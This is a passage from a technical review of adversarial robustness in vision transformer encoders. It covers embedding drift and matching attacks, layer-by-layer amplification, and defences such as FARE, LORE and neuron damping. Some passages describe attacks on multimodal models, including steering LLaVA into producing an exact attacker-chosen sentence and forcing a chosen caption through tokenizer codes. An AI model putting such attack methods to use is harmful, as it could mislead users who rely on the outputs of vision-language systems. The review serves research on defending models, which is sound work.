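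Later work limits this objection. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, extracted non-robust features from a supervised network and trained other kinds of model on them, including a masked autoencoder, a contrastive encoder and a diffusion model (which learns to remove noise from images). In the worst case on CIFAR-10, a method trained on these features reached 31% of the accuracy it reached with ordinary images, while the worst case for robust features was 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. A feature that helps mainly one training method is unlikely to capture what a picture means.

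Some adversarial images may not use predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues instead that many non-robust features are entangled with visible ones, so a perturbation that looks like noise can still be connected to shapes people recognise. Nobody has yet trained a new network on images matched with a DeiT or CLIP encoder, so it is unknown which explanation fits the matched images of Salman and colleagues.

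### How far apart is far

A distance between embeddings means little without a comparison. The natural comparison is the distance between unrelated images, which a matching attack provides if its target is a random picture. On Caffenet, the attack at 10/255 left the altered copy, on average, 12% as far from the target as the source was. By the triangle inequality, the copy had moved an average of at least 88% of the distance between source and target. Sabour and colleagues also found that only 8% of the copies were closer to their source than two images of the source's class are on average. Both results show that the third premise is true for this network.

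The transformer results are less complete. Shams and colleagues report these average cosines:

| Images | Copy and its source | Copy and its target |
|---|---|---|
| APTOS2019 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| RFMiD2020 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| bloodMNIST | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| dermaMNIST | 0.28 | 0.87 |

For vectors of length 1, the APTOS2019 values correspond to distances of 1.15 from the source and 0.57 from the target, so the copy ended up about twice as far from the source, which it looks like, as from the target. The paper doesn't give the cosine between clean sources and clean targets, which would show whether 0.34 is typical for images of unrelated eyes. The other two cosines allow a wide range for it, from −0.22 to 0.80. They put the copy 70 degrees from the source and 33 degrees from the target, so the source and target could be anywhere from 37 to 103 degrees apart.

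If the clean cosine were close to 0.80, the copy would have ended up further from its source than the target is. If it were close to 0.34, the copy would be about as far from its source as a typical unrelated eye. Either way, the movement is large compared with the distance to another patient's image. It could seem smaller compared with the distance between two healthy eyes, which the paper also doesn't report. Centring the embeddings would also help, because retinal photographs look so alike that their embeddings may have a large common part.

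Guo and colleagues divide the change in a response by the response's standard deviation over many clean images, a method that also works for single numbers in an embedding. If the responses follow a bell curve, two random images differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so a change of that size is typical of switching to another image. In a standard ResNet-50, the worst small perturbations moved individual units by more than ten standard deviations. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive. The same measurement on a DeiT would show whether an attack moves the embedding well beyond its usual range.

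### Replies to the objections

Salman and colleagues answer the point about averages by arguing that a high test score is weak evidence of how an encoder behaves on other images, because test sets contain a tiny sample of all possible images. Their procedure searches the space between the samples and finds a failure near every image they tried. This reply is strong where someone may be looking for failures, or where a rare failure could do serious harm, as in medicine. It is weaker as a claim about meaning in general, because a search can find a bad direction near every image even when such directions are rare, as the calculation for random perturbations shows.

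They also stress that the failure is in the encoder, not in one classifier. When the embeddings match completely, no head can separate the copy from its target, whereas after a label attack a different head might still give the right answer. This makes the result more serious than a wrong label, and none of the objections above changes that.

Shams and colleagues can answer the point about invisible patterns by appealing to what a medical system is for. Doctors grade diabetic eye disease by looking for particular lesions and changes in blood vessels. If a pattern predicts the grade but isn't part of the disease, doctors can't check it, and it may disappear with a different camera. By this standard, a representation that reflects the pattern instead of the lesions has failed, even if the pattern predicts the grade well. Ilyas and colleagues would partly agree, since they hold that models will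 be both robust and interpretable only if developers build human priorities into training.

A further reply is that encoders can come much closer to meeting the stronger requirement of worst-case closeness, so it is not one that every learned representation would fail. Engstrom and colleagues tested adversarially trained ResNet-50s (covered in the section on defences) and could not closely match a target image's embedding while staying near the source image. When they removed the limit on how far the image could change, the result came to look like the target.

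At FC7, Sabour and colleagues matched guides as closely on an untrained network with random orthogonal weights as on the trained one. The test therefore cannot measure how much meaning training has added, but it can show whether anything other than the visible content can control the representation. This is possible in the vision transformers tested so far, which supports a narrower conclusion than the one Shams and colleagues draw: these models' embeddings contain information about what a picture shows, but a small change that people overlook can replace that information.

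## How drift grows through the layers of ViT and DeiT

In a successful matching attack, the perturbed image's patches are close to the source's when they enter the encoder, but its embedding is close to the target's, so the change must grow inside the encoder. Islam and colleagues traced this growth through a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. They took five images from each of 100 classes, picked a random target image for each, and ran the matching attack on the final class token. They then compared the 500 pairs of clean and perturbed images after each of the 12 blocks, numbered 0 to 11.

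### The class token in each block

The average cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed class tokens stayed high in blocks 0 to 2. It fell gradually in blocks 3 to 8 and sharply in blocks 9 to 11, where the perturbed token became more similar to the target's. Islam and colleagues plot these averages without listing the values. They conclude that the early layers already contain the harmful change in a hidden form and later layers amplify it.

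The high cosine similarity in the first blocks could mean that the perturbation has had little effect so far, or only that the class token doesn't yet contain much about any image. The class token starts out the same for every image, so even unrelated images can have similar class tokens at first. The plot also includes the similarity between source and target, which is the right baseline. The gap between the two curves is more informative than the height of either.

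A pure drift attack might produce a different curve. It has no specific target, so it might disturb the class token earlier or more evenly.

The perturbations may also have been fairly large. The attack stopped after 2,000 steps, or once the final cosine with the target reached 0.97 and the l2 distance between the source and its perturbed copy was at most 36. The paper doesn't give the pixel scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 36 is a root-mean-square change of about 24/255, or 20.6 dB, which is more than an l-infinity bound of 16/255 allows. On a scale from −1 to 1, which some ViT implementations use, the change would be about 12/255. On a scale from 0 to 255, it would be less than a tenth of one colour level, and saving the image to a file would erase it. Many images may have changed by much less than the limit, but the paper reports no average.

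### Steady growth can look sudden

The sharp fall in the last three blocks suggests that they do something the earlier blocks don't. However, cosine hardly responds to small changes, so the same curve can come from steady growth. Suppose the part of the change perpendicular to the class token starts at 1% of the token's length and grows by a factor of 1.6 in every block. If t is its size relative to the token, the cosine is 1/√(1 + t²), as in the earlier derivation:

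| Blocks passed | t | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 2.81 | 0.33 |

All 12 blocks amplify the change equally, yet the cosine barely changes through the first half of the network and then drops sharply. Dividing the size of the change after each block by its size before the block would show which blocks amplify it most.

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) made this kind of measurement on convolutional networks. They divided the squared change in each layer's features by the number of features, then calculated how many times larger the result became from one layer to the next. They first recorded the normal range of growth under harmless changes such as crops, flips and random noise. Under label attacks, 88% of images exceeded this range at one or more layers, compared with 4% of harmlessly altered images.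 On average, the largest growth factor made up 70% of the sum of all the factors. In the steady example above, it would make up about 8%.

Most of the growth in those networks happened in one or two places. Yun and colleagues measured this in ResNet and VGG networks and used a ViT-B/16 only to test a detector, so their results don't show whether growth in a vision transformer is steady or sudden.

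### How a block passes on a change

A block adds a correction to its input, so its output is z + g(z), where g(z) is the combined correction from attention and the MLP. If G is the Jacobian of g, a small change Δ in the tokens becomes

Δ_next ≈ (I + G) Δ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves Δ as it is. After 12 blocks, a small perturbation δ of the pixels has changed the tokens by about

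(I + G₁₂) · · · (I + G₂)(I + G₁) E δ

where E is the patch projection. With the final layer normalisation added, this product gives the encoder's Jacobian J, which determined the most sensitive directions in the one-step approximation. Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Later Is Better*, use the same kind of product for a disturbance that starts inside the network. It passes only through the layers above its starting point, so an early disturbance has more chances to grow.

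Multiplying out the first two blocks gives

(I + G₂)(I + G₁) = I + G₁ + G₂ + G₂G₁

The four terms are the original change, the separate correction that each of the two blocks makes to it, and the second block's response to the first block's correction. Twelve blocks give 4,096 such terms. The residual connections carry the original change through every block, but only in the patch tokens, because the perturbation never alters the class token's starting value. All of the class token's drift therefore passes through attention at least once.

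How much a change grows depends on whether successive blocks amplify the same directions. Suppose one block doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, while the next block does the reverse. Each can double a change, but together they leave every change at its original size. If both blocks doubled the first coordinate, a change in that direction would grow fourfold. Backpropagation runs through all the blocks, so a gradient attack automatically finds changes that grow over many of them.

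Layer normalisation also affects how drift grows. It divides each token by the standard deviation of its numbers, so it doubles a small change in a token with a standard deviation of 0.5 and reduces it to a quarter in a token with a standard deviation of 4. It also removes any change that only lengthens the token's vector (measured from its mean) or adds the same amount to every number. The residual connection bypasses this step, so a change in length alone can pass through the network without altering the corrections that the layers add, until the final layer normalisation removes it.

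Islam and colleagues measured patch tokens at three points in each block: the output of attention, the output of the MLP, and the sum after the residual connection. In blocks 0 to 2, between 80% and 100% of the vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their clean values. The MLP outputs diverged most in the middle blocks, and the attention outputs in the last three. The sums stayed closer to their clean values than either output did, even in late blocks. They conclude that MLPs are the most susceptible part of the network.

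These cosines don't support such a ranking because they ignore the size of each correction. Suppose a token is (10, 0) and an attack changes its correction from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The cosine between the two corrections is 0, but the sum only changes from (11, 0) to (10, 1), and the cosine between those is 0.995. A large correction that turned only slightly could move the token further. This may also explain much of the high similarity after the residual connections.

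### What limits attention's response

A perturbation can change the output of attention in two ways. It can change the values being averaged or the weights in the average. The second effect depends on how a token divides its attention. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved that the softmax, which converts scores into weights, can magnify a small change in the scores by at most

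p₁ (1 − p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the token's two largest attention weights. This limit is greatest, at 0.5, when a token splits its attention equally between two others. It is 0.04 when the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and 0.005 when a token attends equally to all 197. A token that attends almost entirely to one patch, or equally to every patch, is therefore hard to redirect with a small change.

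They use this to limit the Jacobian of a whole attention head:

‖J_head‖ ≤ ‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ m)

Here ‖·‖ is the largest singular value, X contains the input tokens, P the attention weights and W_V the value weights. A combines the query and key weights, and m is the softmax's largest magnification for any token. The first term covers changes in the values and the second covers changes in the attention weights. On 5,000 ImageNet images, this limit was closer to the true value than earlier limits in every head and layer of a ViT-L.

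Yudin and colleagues then trained ViT-B with a penalty on this magnification, which considerably reduced the Jacobian norm of the whole model after the patch projection. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under a four-step PGD label attack at 4/255 rose from 13.1% to 18.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. The Jacobian norm therefore seems to matter for robustness, but most attacks still succeeded against the model trained with the penalty.

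This limit depends on the input because no single limit can cover all inputs. A function is Lipschitz if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input, for some constant K. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that ordinary dot-product attention has no such constant. For example, suppose three tokens are the single numbers 0, 10 and −10, and the score between two tokens is their product. The first token scores 0 with all three, so it weights them equally and its output is 0. Moving it to 0.01 moves its output to about 0.67, which is 67 times as far. If the other two tokens were 100 and −100, a very small movement would grow 6,667 times, and larger tokens would raise the factor without limit.

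*Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers via Cauchy Problem* (Wang and Ruan, 2022) argues that vision transformers are nevertheless Lipschitz, because pixel values are bounded. This is compatible with the theorem, which relies on tokens of unlimited size. Many local bounds hold only for inputs within a certain distance of some point. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that these bounds grow with the number of tokens and the size of the inputs.

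A finite limit can still be too large to be useful. Wang and Ruan computed the exact largest singular value of each block's Jacobian for some very small ViTs, with 128 numbers per token, trained on CIFAR-10. In a model with eight blocks and one attention head, these values averaged 7.2. With the residual connections included, the blocks together could then magnify a change by at most 8.2⁸, or about 20 million times. The embedding of an ordinary image cannot undergo anything close to this growth. In ViT-B, for example, the final layer normalisation keeps any two embeddings within about 55 of each other before the learned scale.

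The singular values were highest in the first and last layers. The class-token curve in ViT-B can still start flat, because early growth would hardly change the cosine. The singular values also predicted robustness poorly among these ViTs. An eight-block model with four heads had a higher average singular value (10.0) than the single-head model, but classified slightly more images correctly under PGD (46.3% against 44.2%).

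### Sensitive directions are rare

Salman and colleagues computed the Jacobian of the whole encoder at individual images for ImageBind's ViT-H, an image-text encoder. A few singular values were much larger than the rest. When the researchers moved an image a short way along each singular vector, the embedding changed at a rate close to the corresponding singular value, so the linear approximation works for small steps on this encoder.

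Directions found by the matching attack changed the embedding about 100 times as fast as random directions, and about 10,000 times as fast as random directions from the Jacobian's null space, where the linear approximation predicts no change.

The factor of 100 gives a rough idea of how few sensitive directions there are. If the largest singular value is at least 100 times the typical random rate, then by the earlier formula for random perturbations, the squared singular values sum to at most about 15 times the square of the largest. The Jacobian's total sensitivity is therefore no greater than that of about 15 directions as strong as the strongest one, although an embedding of 1,024 numbers could have 1,024 such directions.

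The singular values also differed notably between a clean image and its perturbed copy, so the encoder's sensitivities differ between the two. When Salman and colleagues applied the perturbation gradually for one pair of images, the cosine with the clean embedding changed roughly in proportion, with no sudden switch. They suggest that other vision transformers should behave similarly, but they report these Jacobian measurements only for the ViT-H, not for a supervised ViT or a DeiT.

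For DeiT-S, Cha and colleagues measured the effect of random noise inside the network. They were studying how to speed up transformers by removing tokens, and wanted to know where an error does most damage. After a given block, they added noise to every patch token equal to 10% of the token's length, left the class token alone, and recorded the relative change in the final class token. Dividing this by 0.1 gives the amplification, so a value of 0.6 means that the final class token changed by 6%. The averages over 1,024 images were:

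| Images | Noise added after blocks 1 to 4 | Noise added after blocks 9 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| With Gaussian noise | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Out of focus | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| With fog | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Heavily compressed (JPEG) | 0.77 | 0.23 |

Earlier noise had a larger effect in every case, which fits the product of Jacobians. However, all the values are below 1, so the relative change was smaller in the class token than in the patch tokens. More layers therefore don't guarantee growth. The nearly complete change in a matching attack depends on a perturbation aligned with the few directions the network amplifies.

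Early noise also affected degraded images more than clean ones. An adversarial perturbation might raise a network's sensitivity in the same way, which would make the later steps of an attack easier, but Cha and colleagues didn't test adversarial images.

The effect of random noise in a layer is also a poor predictor of the effect of an attack on that layer. Noise in the last blocks of DeiT-S moved the final class token least, but attacks on the last layers of DINOv2 ViT-S moved it most.

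### Which neurons change

Islam and colleagues also looked at individual neurons, the single numbers that each layer computes. They scored each neuron's importance by multiplying its activation by its gradient and summing over the patches, then listed the top 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 2% of neurons for the clean image and for its perturbed copy. They call a neuron adversarial if it appears only on the perturbed image's list.

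Few neurons were adversarial in blocks 0 to 2. With lists of 1% or more, the share reached 30% to 40% in the middle blocks, and with lists of 2% it peaked at 60% to 70% in the late blocks. The share rose earlier in the MLPs than in attention, and fell sharply at the very end. These shares measure how much the ranking changed, not how far the activations moved, so a neuron just below the cut-off on a clean image can become adversarial through a tiny change.

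The paper attributes the final fall to the last layers' focus on the features of a class, and suggests that normalisation and residual connections may also contribute. A simpler explanation for the last MLP is that, if the head uses only the class token, nothing this MLP does to the patch tokens can affect the prediction. Their gradients are then zero for both images, which leaves little basis for the lists to differ. Cha and colleagues likewise found that disturbing the patch tokens in DeiT-S after the last block had no effect.

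### Damping the early neurons

The measurements so far show that small early changes come before large late ones. To test whether the early changes cause the later drift, Islam and colleagues reduced the activity of the adversarial neurons and checked whether the model recovered. Their method, NeuroShield-ViT, combines the adversarial neurons from a set of calibration pairs and multiplies their activations by a fixed factor, usually 0.1, without retraining the model. For the main results, they used 50 of 200 calibration pairs and tested on 200 images from each dataset.

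On ViT-B, damping neurons raised accuracy under the matching attack from 0% to 71.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%. Damping neurons in block 0 alone already gave high accuracy under attack, and adding later blocks changed little. When damping started from the last block and moved backwards, accuracy stayed near zero until it included nearly all the blocks, back to about block 3.

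This result could mean that an early change causes the late drift, or only that the perturbation no longer works on the altered network. The attack tunes every pixel to the original network, and changing the first block changes the input to all later blocks, so even an arbitrary change there might make the perturbation fail. Damping the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same block would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report this control.

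Its comparison with randomised smoothing comes close to such a control. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and combines the predictions, raised accuracy under the matching attack to 45.8% without selecting any neurons. Much of the recovery may therefore occur because the perturbations are fragile.

In a test of different settings on ViT-B, accuracy also depended heavily on the amount of damping. Using more calibration pairs marks more neurons as adversarial. With lists of 2%, halving the activations gave an accuracy of 45% when the list came from 5% of the pairs and 74% when it came from all of them. Switching the neurons off completely gave 67% with the small set and 28% with the full set. (The table doesn't list the attack used.) Damping a few neurons strongly thus gave similar results to damping many mildly, which makes it harder to attribute the recovery to a particular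 group of neurons.

The neurons did carry over between sets of classes. With neurons selected on the ten classes of Imagenette, ViT-B was 71.0% accurate on the 100-class set under the matching attack, and 60.0% accurate under a 100-step PGD label attack. This could mean that the method finds weaknesses common to many images, or that damping block 0 disrupts most perturbations computed without the damping.

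The selection requires pairs of clean and adversarially perturbed images. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the method less effective against new kinds of attack. They report no attack that takes the damping into account. Such an attack would be easy to build, because multiplying some activations by 0.1 doesn't block the gradient, and PGD could run directly on the damped network. The reported accuracies therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

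The experiment measured accuracy, which can recover while the embedding is still far from its clean position. Measuring the cosine similarity at each block again, with the damping in place, would show whether the drift in the later blocks had shrunk.

### ViT and DeiT side by side

Islam and colleagues ran the same attacks on two sizes of ViT and DeiT. The table shows accuracy on the 100-class ImageNet set in per cent, first without and then with damping:

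| Model | Clean | FGSM (one step) | Matching attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 81.5 / 71.0 | 54.2 / 53.2 | 0.0 / 24.0 | 11.3 / 40.7 | 1.0 / 33.0 |
| DeiT-S | 84.7 / 78.1 | 62.0 / 62.0 | 0.0 / 62.7 | 10.1 / 60.3 | 6.2 / 60.4 |
| ViT-B | 88.0 / 85.7 | 68.0 / 72.3 | 0.0 / 71.6 | 20.2 / 70.3 | 11.7 / 71.3 |
| DeiT-B | 79.0 / 72.7 | 68.0 / 68.0 | 2.4 / 64.3 | 24.1 / 44.2 | 10.0 / 52.3 |

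Without damping, the matching attack defeats all four models almost completely, so its results don't show which is most robust. The label attacks don't rank the models consistently either. Under 100 steps of PGD, DeiT-S classifies more images correctly than ViT-S on this set, but fewer on Imagenette (5.2% against 7.5%). The paper gives no perturbation bound for PGD.

Damping produces larger differences between ViT and DeiT, but which one does better depends on model size. Under the matching attack, DeiT does much better than ViT at the Small size and somewhat worse at the Base size. The same happens on Imagenette, where the damped accuracies are 25.0% for ViT-S, 68.9% for DeiT-S, 77.8% for ViT-B and 65.7% for DeiT-B. No single effect of the DeiT training recipe therefore explains all four results. Islam and colleagues explored the damping settings on ViT-B, so the other models might do better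 with different settings.

The two small models may differ in more than their training, because developers have used the name ViT-S for more than one design. The ViT-S that Aldahdooh and colleagues attacked has 8 blocks instead of DeiT-S's 12, with much wider tokens and 49 million parameters. Islam and colleagues don't describe their ViT-S. ViT-B and DeiT-B are a better comparison because they have the same layers. Their seven-point gap under the matching attack could be chance, since it was measured on 200 test images, but the 12-point gap on Imagenette is less likely to be.

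These numbers can't show whether drift grows faster in ViT or in DeiT, because the block-by-block cosines come only from ViT-B under a matching attack and the amplification values only from DeiT-S with random noise. Aldahdooh and colleagues compared several sizes of ViT with other architectures under label attacks, but did not include DeiT. Salman and colleagues matched embeddings on DeiT, but did not measure its intermediate layers. A fair comparison would require running the same drift attack on a ViT-B and a DeiT-B trained on the same images, and measuring the change after every block.

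## Defences that reduce drift

Neuron damping leaves an encoder's weights unchanged, and its published results assume an attacker who doesn't know about it. Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues used for classifiers, reduces drift more directly by retraining the encoder on perturbed images. At each training step, PGD searches for the worst perturbation against the current weights, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to do better on the perturbed image. The ResNet-50s whose embeddings Engstrom and colleagues could not closely match were trained this way, using labels. An encoder that serves many different heads needs a version of this training that doesn't use labels.

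### Training towards the original embedding

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced such a version under the name FARE. It starts with two copies of a trained encoder. One copy, f₀, stays frozen. The other, f, learns by solving

min over f of Σ_x max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

The inner maximisation is a drift attack on f, approximated with ten PGD steps. The outer minimisation then moves the attacked embedding back towards the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. The frozen copy supplies this target, so any collection of unlabelled images will do. Before the first update f equals f₀, so the inner objective has zero gradient at the clean image, as in any other drift attack, and the attack needs a random start.

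The fixed target f₀(x) prevents f from giving every image the same embedding. Training f only to reduce its own drift, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, would not work, because an encoder that gives every image the same embedding has no drift but is useless.

It also explains why old heads keep working. Suppose the new embedding stays within r of the old clean one under every allowed perturbation. This includes the unperturbed image (δ = 0), so the new clean embedding is also within r of the old one. An old head therefore receives almost the same vectors as before, and by the triangle inequality the new encoder's drift is at most 2r. In the earlier two-class example, the head kept the label A as long as the embedding stayed within 0.71 of (2, 1, 0). With r = 0.5, it would give that label to the clean image and every perturbed copy within the bound. In practice r is uncertain, because PGD can miss the worst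 perturbation.

For CLIP, Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine between an image and any text prompt changes by at most 2‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ / ‖f₀(x)‖, where f₀(x) is the image's old embedding and f(x) is its new one. If the old embedding has length 10 and the new one is 0.5 away, the limit is 0.1. They use distance in the loss because a cosine loss would let training change the length of the embeddings. A change in length doesn't affect a zero-shot classifier, but it can affect vision-language models, which use the embeddings without normalising them.

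### Clean and attacked accuracy

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 for two epochs on ImageNet images, at about 0.2% of the cost of training CLIP. They compared the result with TeCoA, an older method that uses ImageNet's labels to train CLIP's zero-shot classifier on perturbed images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, on ImageNet and averaged over 13 other datasets:

| Encoder and training bound | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
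|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

These are label attacks, run for 100 steps directly on each fine-tuned model. TeCoA, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, does better than FARE on ImageNet, but FARE keeps more of CLIP's clean accuracy on other datasets. FARE still loses 12 points on average at the larger training bound, and much more on some datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, clean accuracy falls from 62.6% to 18.3%.

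FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA in the last column comes from a single dataset, PCAM, where the task is to detect whether a tissue sample contains a tumour. FARE scores 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% under attack, which is what a model gets by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, the two averages are 31.0% and 30.9%.

Swapping the new encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining the connector or the language model tests whether components trained with the original encoder still work. With the encoder trained at 4/255, the caption score on clean COCO images fell from 115.5 to 102.4. Under an attack on the whole model at 4/255, the score was 40.9, compared with 3.1 for the original encoder. The defence preserves much of the clean performance, but an attacker can still remove more than half of the caption score.

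### Why the attacker has to know

An easier test of the same model can be misleading. Schlarmann and colleagues also gave LLaVA with FARE the images they had computed against LLaVA with the original CLIP. The caption score was 105.3, slightly above the clean score, which covers a larger set of images. At the same bound of 4/255, LLaVA with FARE thus appears to lose none of its caption score when the attacker ignores the defence, but 60% when the attacker takes it into account.

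As with neuron damping and full fine-tuning, old perturbations may fail only because they were tuned to the original encoder. An attacker can tune new ones to the altered system, so the failure of the old ones is weak evidence that the encoder has lost its sensitive directions.

An attacker who knows the defence computes gradients through it. This is simple for FARE, which only changes the model's weights. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker must average gradients over many draws of the noise. If a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, the attacker can use a straight-through estimator, which applies the step when computing the output but skips it when computing the gradient.

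A test of a defence also has to run the attack for enough steps. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence of the attacker's choice, such as advice to sell one's stocks. With 10,000 steps, the attack succeeded every time against the original CLIP encoder and failed in all 150 attempts against the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. They note that an attack with 500 steps would have been far less successful even against the undefended model. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless the same attack, with the same settings, succeeds without the defence.

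### LORE and later training methods

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, address FARE's loss of clean accuracy. They found that clean accuracy drops sharply early in FARE's training, especially at bounds of 8/255 and above. Their method keeps FARE's loss and adds a limit on how far the clean embedding may move:

‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ ‖f₀(x)‖²

With ρ = 0.1, for example, the embedding may move by up to 32% of its length, which turns it by at most 18 degrees. A small extra network sets a penalty weight for each image, raising it when the clean embedding goes beyond the limit and lowering it when the embedding is well inside it. A fixed weight for all images gave a worse balance between accuracy on clean and attacked images.

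The table compares the two methods, with accuracies in per cent. The CLIP rows average over 13 datasets, and the DINOv2 rows use ImageNet with an unchanged classification head:

| Encoder and training bound | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, 4/255 | LORE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 2/255 | 54.1 | 57.0 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 44.7 | 50.2 | 18.2 | 22.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14, 4/255 | 69.2 | 77.3 | 30.7 | 30.3 |
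| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, 4/255 | 78.3 | 80.2 | 44.0 | 49.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, 8/255 | 69.4 | 80.5 | 44.1 | 48.5 |

The attacks run on the defended encoders, so the attacker knows the defence. LORE keeps more clean accuracy in every row and is more robust in all but one. It still loses considerable clean accuracy compared with the original CLIP ViT-B/32, which averages 64.0% on clean images. The results for DINOv2 matter most for drift attacks, because they show that the approach also works on an encoder trained without text.

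Most of the work on CLIP in 2026 uses FARE as a baseline or a component. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one encoder with FARE's loss and another with TeCoA's, trains them to learn from each other and merges their weights. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) returns to using text and keeps perturbed images close to a varied set of descriptions. Its main results are at 1/255, a quarter of the larger bound in the tables above, so it's unclear from them whether it improves on LORE. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) also returns to using text, in the form of captioned images like those CLIP was first trained on.

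Other papers use FARE's loss, or a similar one, for tasks beyond classification. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) combines the frozen target with a loss on the ranking of search results, for systems that recognise where a photograph was taken. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses a similar loss to defend robots against visible patches rather than faint changes to the whole image. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applies the loss to models that predict how their surroundings will change. It found that training on ImageNet was not enough for these models and that the encoder needed images from the task itself, so fine-tuning once on general photographs may not protect every use.

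### Discrete image tokenizers

Some multimodal models use a discrete image tokeniser. Its encoder turns the image into a sequence of embedding vectors, and its quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list called the codebook. The rest of the model receives only these entries, called codes.

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, attack the vectors before this replacement. If h_i is the i-th vector, their drift attack solves

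maximise Σ_i ‖h_i(x + δ) − h_i(x)‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attack doesn't need labels or the codebook. Attacking the codes directly would be difficult because most small changes leave them the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Quantisation is another reason that drift and harm can differ. Suppose the codebook contains only 0 and 1, and a clean vector is 0.4, so its code is 0. Moving it to 0.6 changes the code to 1, while moving it to −1 causes seven times as much drift but leaves the code at 0. A drift attack could cause large changes like this that don't affect the code, but tests suggest that it mostly doesn't. On classifiers built on three tokenizers (TiTok, FlexTok and UniTok), the drift attack often did nearly as much damage as a label attack on the whole classifier, although it was somewhat weaker at small bounds.

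Tokenizers come with a decoder that turns codes back into pictures, so the damage is visible. TiTok's reconstructions of attacked images were badly distorted, while FlexTok's still showed recognisable subjects. The attacks reduced classification accuracy by similar amounts on both, so a wrong label is again a poor measure of how much of the picture the representation has lost. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also used a matching attack, which made an image's codes resemble those of another picture. A language model then produced the caption they wanted, although they had no direct access to that model.

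Their defence is FARE's loss applied to every h_i, with one epoch of training on ImageNet images. Only the encoder changes, while the codebook, the decoder and any language model stay as they were. Quantisation should help here, because a vector that returns close enough to its old position gets exactly its old code. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for two systems, FuseLIP, which uses TiTok, and UniTok:

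| Training bound | FuseLIP, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | UniTok, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 74.6 | 52.1 | 27.0 | 82.4 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
| 8/255 | 72.2 | 55.2 | 38.3 | 77.8 | 65.1 | 50.1 |
| 12/255 | 68.1 | 55.3 | 40.0 | 72.8 | 61.8 | 51.5 |
| 16/255 | 63.5 | 52.6 | 40.6 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 49.3 |

Training with a perturbation bound of 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 5 to 6 points on average and gives most of the available robustness. Larger bounds mainly reduce clean accuracy further. Results are worse on full ImageNet, where this training reduces UniTok's clean accuracy from 67.3% to 58.3%, and its accuracy under attack at 4/255 is 23.6%.

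For FuseLIP, the attacker knows the defence and attacks the whole system, using a straight-through estimator to approximate gradients through the quantiser. A better approximation might find stronger perturbations. But the same attack reduced the undefended system to 0.6%, so the approximation isn't the main reason for the improvement.

### Combining encoders by their confidence

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, claim that their defence, ZePAD, loses no accuracy on clean images. It uses three encoders. Two are public self-supervised encoders that the defender fine-tunes on perturbed images, using both labels and a loss on the features. The defender trains the third only on local, clean images. Each encoder has its own head, and ZePAD combines the heads' predictions according to their confidence. The third encoder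 is meant to be more confident on clean images, and the other two on attacked ones.

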